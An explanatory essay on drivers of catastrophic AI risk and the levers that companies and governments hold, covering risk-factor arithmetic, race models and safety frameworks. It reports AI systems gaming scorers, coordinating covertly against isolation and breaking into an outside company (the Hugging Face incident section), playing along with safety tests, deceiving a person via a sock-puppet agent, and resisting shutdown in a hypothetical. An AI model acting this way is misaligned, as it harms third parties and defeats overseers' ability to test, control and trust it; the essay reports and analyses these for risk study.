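# Drivers of catastrophic AI risk and who can change them

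## What is the difference between a driver of AI risk and a lever?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, lasting social breakdown or permanent loss of human control. People might cause such harm deliberately, for instance by using an AI system to help design a pathogen. An AI system might also cause it by pursuing goals nobody intended it to have. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how likely such harm is and what would cause it. Proposed causes include competition between companies, rivalry between states and tests that fail to catch dangerous behaviour.

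A driver is a condition that raises the probability or severity of an AI catastrophe. A lever is an action that an identifiable actor can take to change a driver or weaken its effect. Competition between AI companies is a driver, and no single person or body can decide to end it. A lever that a legislature could use is a law requiring every company to run the same safety tests before it releases a model. The companies would still compete, but none of them could get ahead by skipping the tests.

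Most discussions of AI risk also use a few other terms. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run their models, and much of the progress in AI has come from using more of it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A very capable model can still be badly aligned. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. People worry that this loop might move too fast for them to check each new system before the next one arrives.

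Much of the literature separates conditions from actions. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of research in the field, first covers "strategic parameters", meaning features of the world such as the path of AI development, who is likely to deploy the systems and the policy conditions. It then covers the actors, the levers each of them holds, and the ways others might influence whether those actors use them. Earlier, Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that changeability matters in its own right. Other things equal, he held, a risk is more serious if it is fairly probable and if human action can greatly raise or lower that probability.

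### How big is a driver?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out a way to put a number on a driver, which he calls an "existential risk factor". He said in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that a loose version of the idea had been around for a long time and he wanted to make it precise. People usually divide the total risk by what finally does the damage, such as asteroids, engineered pandemics or AI. Ord cuts across those categories by asking how much lower the total risk over the coming century would be without a given condition.

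Ord's main example is war between great powers. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and guessed that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of that risk, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. This estimate doesn't depend on such a war killing everyone. Ord argued that without the threat of it, countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons, and so would handle other dangers better. One can compare the figure directly with his estimate for asteroids, which is far below 1%, because both are in the same unit.

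In symbols, let P(f) be the probability of catastrophe when a factor stands at level f. If f₀ is its present level and f_min the lowest it could reach, then

contribution of the factor = P(f₀) − P(f_min).

This measures the factor as a whole. But hardly anyone can abolish great-power rivalry, and for an actor who can only nudge it, the useful quantity is the slope of P at f₀, which is how much the risk changes with a small shift from the current level. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies are racing to build a dangerous system and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe by cutting corners. The risk is 8% with all ten in the race, 7.9% with nine, and 1% with none. The race contributes 7 percentage points, but persuading one company to drop out lowers the risk by only 0.1 points.

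Some conditions are not safest at their lowest level. Secrecy in AI research may be one of them, because a company that publishes everything gives its most dangerous methods to anyone who wants them. However, outsiders cannot check a company that publishes nothing.

Ord's figures also cover a narrower class of events than catastrophic risk does. Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes his definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and a disaster that killed a billion people might not meet that definition. We can therefore apply his method to catastrophic AI risk, but not his numbers. *Risk factors for s-risks*, an essay on outcomes involving suffering on a vast scale, counts anything that makes such outcomes more likely or more severe as a risk factor. Drivers of AI risk likewise include conditions that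 make AI disasters more severe, because more of those disasters will then be catastrophic even if the total number stays the same.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues he was uneasy that his concept of a risk factor might tempt people who care about existential risk into generic good works, on the grounds that nearly everything affects some risk factor. One of his reasons applies fully to AI. A factor can be very big and still be a poor thing to work on, because "almost everything actually bears upon it" and any one contribution is tiny compared with the rest.

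### How strong is a lever?

The strength of a lever is the fall in risk to expect from pulling it, after allowing for the chance that its holder pulls it and keeps it pulled, and for side effects. As a rough formula:

strength ≈ (chance that the holder pulls the lever and keeps it up) × (how far the lever moves the driver) × (how much risk falls per unit of the driver) − (risk added through other drivers).

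In an invented example, driver A accounts for 5 percentage points of risk, but the best available lever moves it only 2% of the way from its present level to its lowest. Driver B accounts for 1 point, and a lever can move it halfway to its lowest level. If risk falls in proportion to how far a driver moves, whoever holds each lever is certain to use it, and neither lever has side effects, then the lever on A removes 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 points and the lever on B removes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points. B is therefore the better target by a factor of five, even though A accounts for more of the risk.

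Because of that margin, B's lever is stronger even if the holder of A's lever is certain to act, as long as B's holder has a better than one in five chance of acting. Suppose that chance is 60%, and the lever on B also adds an expected 0.1 points of risk elsewhere. Its strength is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2 points, still twice the strength of A's.

The formula is crude in at least two ways. It assigns no value to a lever that somebody pulls and later releases, although two years of a planned five-year measure may be worth a good deal. It also treats the slope as constant, which is wrong in cases like the ten racing companies, where the last few withdrawals account for nearly all of the effect. The formula is better for catching tenfold errors than for choosing between levers with similar estimated values.

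The final step, subtracting a measure's harms, is easy to forget because the people who propose a measure rarely look for them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes a side effect of almost any penalty for dangerous conduct. Blaming people more for creating or hiding a catastrophic risk should improve prevention, but fear of blame also gives people a motive to conceal what they know, and concealment can create risks or make them worse. By this reasoning, a law that made AI companies pay heavily for every accident might make them more careful but leave everyone else less well informed. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, add that imperfect recommendations can do harm by looking like "too easy" solutions and blocking important further work.

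### Why the shares do not add up

It would be convenient if the contributions of all the drivers summed to the total risk, like slices of a pie. They do not, and the model in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues makes the reason plain. Their subject is human extinction, and they describe three layers of defence against it. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes at all. Response lowers the chance that a catastrophe, once it has begun, grows to a global scale. Resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everybody or rules out recovery. A danger has to get past all three, so the probability of extinction from it is a product:

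p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience.

With invented values of c = 20%, g = 50% and e = 10%, p is 1%. Halving any one of the three lowers p to 0.5%, and reducing any one to zero removes the risk entirely. By Ord's measure, then, failures of prevention, response and resilience each account for 100% of the risk, for a total of 300%. The total can exceed 100% because the outcome needs all three failures, so the measure attributes the whole risk to each one.

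When several drivers of AI risk are each necessary, or nearly so, their contributions add up to more than the total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, but would be 2% without a race between companies and 3% if tests of AI models were reliable. The race then contributes 8 percentage points and the unreliable tests 7, which together make 150% of the total. If fixing both would leave a risk of 1%, fixing the tests after the race has ended reduces the risk by only 1 point, not 7. Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that once one factor is gone, eliminating a second no longer has the effect its own figure suggests.

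Conversely, a lever can look worthless when one actor pulls it but be strong when two actors pull it together. If either of two companies would release the same dangerous model, stopping only one of them does not reduce the risk. By Ord's measure, each company alone therefore contributes nothing to that risk, although the two together contribute all of it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the risk as a product of probabilities, one for each layer, so halving any of them halves the risk. They advise comparing layers by how many times one can afford to halve each probability. A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve even once. In their example, a large asteroid impact is nearly certain to cause a global disaster whatever the response, so the money should go into deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food supplies for afterwards. Where every layer has a decent chance of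 working, a large enough budget should be spread across all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

AI risks fall into more than one category in this scheme. One of their examples is an AI agent that learns rapidly, in a way nobody foresaw, and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class its growth as a "leverage" risk, meaning that the damage scales up in very few steps and leaves few chances to intervene. They class its last stage as an "agency" risk, in which a deliberate actor tries to reach everyone and may anticipate the survivors' plans. Both g and e could then be high and hard to reduce, so prevention would matter most. If terrorists release an engineered pandemic, with or without an AI system's help, it spreads in many small steps, so there is more time to respond, and it may never reach isolated communities. Someone who fears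 the first scenario and someone who fears the second can agree about the total risk and still reasonably disagree about which levers are strong.

The third term also matters somewhat less when the concern is catastrophe in general. A global disaster that causes mass death is a catastrophe even if humanity survives, and its probability is c × g. Resilience still affects whether the social breakdown that follows lasts.

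Some conditions weaken several layers of defence without being dangerous in themselves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call them underlying risk factors and give the example of regional wars, which can hinder the cooperation that many defences depend on even if they don't spread. Such a condition can be far removed from the disaster, so inspecting the site alone may not reveal it. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion prevented the normal precaution of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

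### Causes and companions

A factor can also rise and fall with the risk without causing any of it. Suppose the companies with the largest safety teams also train the most dangerous models, because only the richest companies can afford either. A survey would then show a correlation between safety staff and danger, and a reader who assumed that the staff caused the danger would recommend cutting them.

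Taken literally, Ord's question avoids this mistake. It is about a world in which somebody has changed the factor itself, so comparing companies that happen to differ in that factor doesn't answer it. The mistake gives a wrong value for the third term in the strength formula, the fall in risk per unit of the supposed driver. The true value is zero, or even negative, as it would be for the safety teams.

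For most hazards, data would eventually expose a mistake about what drives the risk. Road engineers, for example, can lower a speed limit and see whether deaths fall. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue, so estimates have to rest on lesser incidents, experiments with models, and arguments about how harm would occur. A claim that some condition drives AI risk is therefore only as good as its account of the steps from that condition to the harm.

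### When the holder has no reason to pull

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that the people who create a risk often have the most leverage over it. Unfortunately, they are also likely to profit from the activity that creates it. They use the term "commons risk" for cases where many parties know about a danger but carry on because each keeps the gain and shares out the damage. They add that even a well-designed policy may not be carried out, because of free-riding.

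In a hypothetical case, a six-month delay to a new model would cost a frontier developer $2 billion in lost sales and prevent $100 billion in expected harm to the world. If the company's owners and staff would bear 1% of that harm, the delay would save them $1 billion and cost them $2 billion, so the company would have a financial reason to refuse even though the benefit to the world is fifty times the cost. If a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, the delay would also prevent less harm, so the lever would be weak both in how much it reduces risk and in how likely the company is to use it.

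For the company's own decision, a lever is strong if pulling it would do a great deal of good, and reluctance to pull it is a fault in the company. The company cannot cite its own unwillingness as evidence that pulling the lever would achieve little, because the choice is its to make. Everyone else has to treat that unwillingness as a fact about the world. A government or foundation that puts its effort into a lever nobody will pull has lowered no risk, and the first term of the formula accounts for this.

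Reluctance can change, and changing it is also a lever. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest insurance as one means, because it makes a company pay now for the expected damage from accidents. The strength of such a measure depends on how much it raises the chance that someone else acts. The lever on driver B removes half a point of risk if its holder acts. If the holder is a company with a 10% chance of acting on its own, a law that raised the chance to 60% would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. If the legislature has a 40% chance of passing the law and keeping it in force, the expected gain from trying is 0.1 points before side effects, the same as the weak lever on driver A would deliver with a willing holder.

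## Which drivers have been proposed, and how do they affect one another?

Eight drivers recur in writing about catastrophic AI risk: competition between companies, rivalry between states, growth in compute, AI systems doing AI research, tests that miss dangerous behaviour, training that rewards the wrong thing, weak security, and institutions that respond slowly. People who stress one of them usually accept several of the others. Much of the argument is about which drivers cause the rest. This affects which ones to target, because a driver that has been reduced can return if its cause remains.

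*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an early and simpler account, lists four sources of risk. Malicious use is intentional: people use AI to cause mass harm, for example by getting help with a pathogen. The AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents in the complex institutions that build AI, such as a company leaking a dangerous model. Rogue AIs, the internal cause, are systems more intelligent than people that people fail to control.

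These sources of risk differ in how directly they cause harm. A terrorist who releases a pathogen kills people directly, whereas a race between companies causes deaths only by leading one of them to do something dangerous. The race is a driver in the strict sense. Malicious use is closer to a way of causing harm, which drivers such as weak security make easier. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised that their sources reinforce one another. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to save money on security, one of its models leaks, and somebody with bad intentions obtains it.

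### The main candidates

The usual argument about competition between companies is that careful testing takes time, and a company that takes the time risks losing customers to one that doesn't. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) treats competition as dangerous because a commercial "race to the bottom" can make other risks more acute, among them loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies.

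Rivalry between states can do harm in two different ways. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an arms race in which militaries give AI weapons more power and autonomy, so that any later loss of control kills more people. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes a route to harm that doesn't require any AI system to malfunction. Countries race to develop AI, the race raises tension between them, and almost any trigger can then turn the tension into war.

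Growth in compute is not one of the four sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues identify. More compute lets a developer train more capable models and run more copies of them at once, but the danger depends on what the models do and who controls them. Compute leads directly to harm only through its energy use, which Chin links to environmental damage when data centres run on carbon-intensive power.

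The case for worrying about AI systems doing AI research has become more concrete. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this process will outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, shares this fear. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance that developers who do not slow down will have superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year.

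The evaluation gap is the difference between how a model performs in tests and how it behaves in use. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's engine software lowered emissions only under laboratory conditions. The US government therefore rewarded cars as clean when they had only passed a test. In 2023 they wrote that an AI system could eventually learn to "play along" with safety tests. By November 2026, Christiano was describing this as current behavior. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he told an audience in Toronto that systems can become aware of a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for.

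Training can produce the behaviour that the tests then miss. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. The ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and training reinforces whatever raises them, including tricks. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a robot arm trained to grasp a ball. Its trainers judged success through a single camera, and the arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball, which looked the same as grasping it. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, regard human feedback as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

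Weak security matters partly because it increases the number of people who can make a bad decision. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of a dangerous model has a 5% chance of using it recklessly. If a leak gives the model to ten groups that decide independently, the chance that at least one uses it recklessly is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Christiano also worries that poor security takes away a company's ability to slow down, because someone might steal a very powerful system, or the techniques behind it, while the company is holding it back for safety reasons.

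The last proposed driver is slow institutions. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. An AI system might also slow the response. In the lecture that Gibbs reports, Christiano imagined a government trying to shut down an AI system while the system recruits human allies and spreads confusion, so that a person on the street cannot tell whether the problem is the AI or a government abusing its power.

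### From hazard to harm

A list of drivers leaves out the steps that lead from them to deaths. Chin tries to fill in those steps by breaking each of six risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence. The hazard is a potential source of harm, often a capability with both good and bad uses. The event releases the hazard, and the consequence is the damage. The six risks are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

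The biological pathway begins when a developer builds an AI design tool for biology, which scientists want for medical research, and makes it available. A malicious actor gets access to the tool, uses it to help design a harmful agent, then produces and releases the agent. People fall ill, and the outbreak may become a pandemic. Chin places some safeguards early in the chain, where developers can limit what the tool can do, and others late, where public health measures can make a pandemic less likely or less severe.

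Each step needs the one before, so blocking any of them stops this particular chain. The drivers make steps easier. Competition may hurry the developer into making the tool available, and a poor test may miss what it can do. If the developer holds the tool back, weak security can still let someone steal a copy. A slow public health response then gives the outbreak time to spread. How much AI helps with the early steps was disputed when Chin wrote. Chin cites one review that found little support for the idea that public language models significantly raise biological risk, and another study that found recent models could give motivated actors significant guidance.

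Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Companies adopt capable AI because it is useful, the AI displaces workers, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their autonomy. Nearly everyone wants the capability that starts this chain, so Chin expects most of the useful measures to come later in the chain, in how society absorbs AI and supports the people it displaces. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes another route, in which people deliberately put a highly capable model into a critical system and then lose control of that system.

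Each of Chin's pathways follows a single scenario, and Chin assigns no probabilities or severities. The pathways can help someone find where an intervention might work, but not estimate how large its effect would be. Chin also notes that many of the risks lie outside the control of the companies that develop the models, and concludes that measures early in the chain are necessary but insufficient.

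### How the drivers connect

Most of the drivers appear in several pathways and also affect one another. The table lists the main influences between them. Amodei, Christiano, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe some of these influences, and the others are inferences from how the drivers work.

| Driver | What raises it | What it raises or worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | Fear of falling behind; theft of models | Military use of AI; governments' reluctance to slow their own companies |
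| Competition between companies | Rivalry between states; faster progress, which makes pauses costlier | Spending on compute; automated research; pressure to cut testing and security |
| Growth in compute | Competition and rivalry | Capability; the number of AI agents running at once |
| AI doing AI research | Competition; compute; more capable models | Speed of progress; shortage of time for testing |
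| Training that rewards the wrong behaviour | Haste; work that is hard to grade | Deception and cheating; the evaluation gap |
| Evaluation gap | Short testing periods; models that recognise tests | Use of models that a developer would otherwise hold back |
| Weak security | Cost-cutting; haste | Leaks, theft and escapes; rivalry |
| Slow institutions | Fast progress; confusion about what is happening | Damage at nearly every stage |

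Rivalry between states and competition between companies come earliest in the causal chain. Both can exist without any technical failure, and each contributes to several other drivers. Growth in compute and the evaluation gap act almost entirely through other drivers. Apart from its emissions, a data centre does little harm if the models in it are safe and used carefully, and a bad test does no harm if the model being tested is harmless. Faulty training and weak security are more immediate causes of harm, because they can directly produce an AI system that does something nobody wanted, in a place where nobody can stop it.

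Being upstream does not by itself make a driver a good target. If each arrow passes on half of any change, then when a driver three arrows from the harm changes, only an eighth of that change reaches the harm along any one route. It would have to act along several routes at once to match a modest change to a driver next to the harm.

Some drivers reinforce one another in loops. Competition leads companies to rely more on AI in their own research, so new models arrive sooner and each one gets less testing. At this faster pace, a company that stops for a month falls further behind, which makes the competition fiercer. Hendrycks and colleagues described a version of this loop in which a research team mistakes general gains in capability for gains in safety. The team unintentionally speeds up development, which adds to the pressure on everyone.

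The size of such a loop depends on how strongly each party reacts. Imagine that company A cuts its testing by 10 days, company B responds with a cut half as large, A responds to that with a cut half as large again, and so on. The two companies together lose

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 days.

A rule that prevented A's first cut would therefore save 20 days of testing, twice the size of the cut itself. If each company matched nine tenths of the other's last cut, the total would be 100 days. If they matched each cut in full, the process would stop only when one of them had no testing left to cut. The total effect of intervening in a feedback loop can be much larger than the immediate effect, and an estimate that leaves out the rival's reaction will be too low.

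Weak security and competition between countries can also make each other worse. Christiano told Patel that if American laboratories race ahead without protecting their work, China could steal a superintelligence while it is still improving, and the laboratories could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. With a rival closer behind, they would have even less time to spend on security. Christiano therefore wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets.

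Automated research could also reduce the danger. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they improve. But if those systems have learned to please their graders, their safety research may look better than it is. More capable AI could therefore lower or raise the risk through its effect on alignment, depending on how well the earlier training went.

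### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

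OpenAI was running a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. Many agents, usually those with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave messages for each other. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack.

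According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the hundreds of agents that attacked an outside company had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR instead found that the agents seemed mainly to be after information about the automatic scorer, so that they could trick it into passing tasks nobody could complete. They had already worked out answers that would have earned a pass, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them and wanted to get around that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented it.

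Weak security was clearly a necessary driver, because the agents could not have coordinated if their isolation had held, and they could not have attacked Hugging Face without a way to reach it. Compute was probably necessary too, because running so many agents at once made the collaboration possible. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

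The natural explanation for why so many agents put the score above the purpose of the test is that training rewarded the wrong behaviour. This is still an inference, because METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training and so does not establish which rewards, if any, gave the agents this tendency. The faulty tasks also mattered, since they gave many agents no honest way to succeed. But a faulty task is a different problem from an evaluation gap, and METR's findings do not settle whether earlier tests had made these models seem safer than they were.

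METR's account does not depend on rivalry between states or competition between companies. A laboratory with no rivals could have made the same mistakes, although haste might have made them more likely. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents defied their developers' intentions. That pattern counts against blaming one careless firm. Shared competitive pressure or shared training methods could explain it equally well, and a count of incidents is not enough to distinguish between them.

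The incident also does not fit Chin's scheme, which classes cyberattacks as intentional misuse involving a single agent. Hundreds of agents acted together in this attack, and no person intended it. The attack also did not depend on a model's release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A law that required safety tests only before release would not have covered that model.

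METR acknowledges that its investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators could not explain why many of the attacking agents stopped early on 12 July, so their findings do not establish that human oversight ended the attack.

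The incident caused little economic damage and hurt nobody, as Amodei acknowledges. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In this forecast, Amodei assumes more capable attackers but says little about how much defenders might improve in the meantime.

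### Which driver matters most?

Christiano argued at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano means a takeover in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. Christiano told Patel that the risk for the next year alone looks more like 10% than 1%. These estimates are one expert's judgements.

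Christiano's main technical concern is training that rewards high scores. Field reports that Christiano gave the example of a UK AI Security Institute test in which a person stood in the way of a task being done by an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent tried to deceive that person and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the first. In a statement on joining OpenAI's board, quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that "rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" could cause an irreversible loss of control.

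Amodei emphasizes earlier causes, namely automated research and the commercial race. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on alignment. Amodei therefore calls for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI advances without halting it. This view is closer to Christiano's than it looks. Ending the race without changing how models are trained would delay the danger of losing control but not remove it, unless somebody used the time to fix the training. If the training were fixed but the race went on, a takeover would be much less likely, but people could still steal the models or use them for attacks.

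Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) disagree more deeply in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they argue that how quickly it affects society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

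They are also less convinced that automated research will cause explosive progress. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. This is compatible with Amodei's observation that AI is already speeding up its own development. Much of the work of building a model is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, and a company can go faster by automating that part alone. The disagreement is about how much progress such automation can produce before further progress requires the kind of judgement that the rejected papers lacked.

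The Hugging Face incident suggests that slow adoption can delay the benefits of AI, and the harms that depend on its wide use, without delaying attacks of this sort. The agents acted from inside a laboratory while OpenAI was testing them, so the attack did not depend on slow-moving organisations such as hospitals or government offices adopting AI.

The incident does less to weaken Kapoor and colleagues' recommendations. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want society to rely on many defences, not only alignment. They consider resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these defences. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would need a great many poorly protected computers, and their owners can start securing them without waiting for the race to slow or for researchers to solve alignment.

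## What can one AI company change on its own?

A frontier developer can stop a training run, hold back a model or tighten its security without anyone's permission. Few other ways to reduce AI risk are as easy. The usual doubt is whether these steps help, since if one company slows down, a less careful rival may overtake it and build the dangerous model instead.

### How a race cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a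 disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's skill, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so it gains the difference, se, that much more often. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, which gives

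s = µ / (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula comes to more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team settles at a safety level of s = 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety drops to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams had e = 0.5 instead, they would take full precautions and the chance of disaster would fall to zero.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know about skill levels. A team that knows its own skill is low will cut corners to make up for it. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader is only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2, so skill counts for twice as much as in the previous example.

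| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because weak teams, which take more risks, are less likely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's skill can be safer than teams that know only their own.

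Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to calculate the effect of one team acting alone, although they do not examine this case. In the example with two teams and a 50% risk, neither team knows its own skill or the other's. Suppose team A now publicly binds itself to complete safety. If team B changed nothing, it would win seven times in eight and the risk would fall only to 44%. But B's head start makes more care worthwhile, so its best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk falls to about 12%.

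With five teams, the same promise achieves far less because the other four still have to beat each other. Their safety rises only from 1/5 to about 1/4, and the risk falls from 80% to about 75%. The promise also has to be binding. Otherwise, once B has become more careful, A could gain by cutting its own precautions, and if B expects this, it has less reason to be careful.

### Where real companies differ

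Real AI companies sell competing products at the same time and replace them every few months or even weeks, rather than running one race with one winner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capability index and three points behind on another. Coming second by that margin isn't disastrous for a company, so it has less reason to take risks than a team in the single-winner model.

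Rivals also know a lot about each other's released models, though less about those still in training. This is close to the case in which everyone knows everyone's skill, where the prediction is that a leader with a slim lead takes hardly any precautions. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 does not fit that prediction.

One reason may be that the model allows only two outcomes, total success and total disaster. Real companies also have smaller accidents, which are expensive. For instance, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. Even a company that cared only about profit would therefore spend some money on safety.

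The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which understates the real danger. An unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and a company in third or fourth place could have the same kind of accident.

### Promises with a way out

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards they will apply when a model reaches certain capabilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks usually include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. If companies kept this commitment whatever their rivals did, it would work like team A's.

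Some of the promises depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the level of danger it calls Critical, even if no release is planned. But it lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities that the framework tracks.

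Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped the policy's central promise not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were already in place. TIME reported the change in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such promises made little sense for one company while its competitors pressed ahead.

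The companies are right that when a dangerous capability is already on sale elsewhere, one company's safeguards against its misuse prevent little additional harm. But these clauses let the least careful developer influence how careful everyone else is. They also remove what made team A's promise valuable, since a rival that speeds up can expect the others to follow.

### What OpenAI's pauses delayed

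OpenAI slowed model development in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. During the pause, engineers secured the training systems and extended monitoring of the models' behavior.

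The pause was partial. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold beyond the two weeks, as did many jobs involving Astra. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after announcing the pause.

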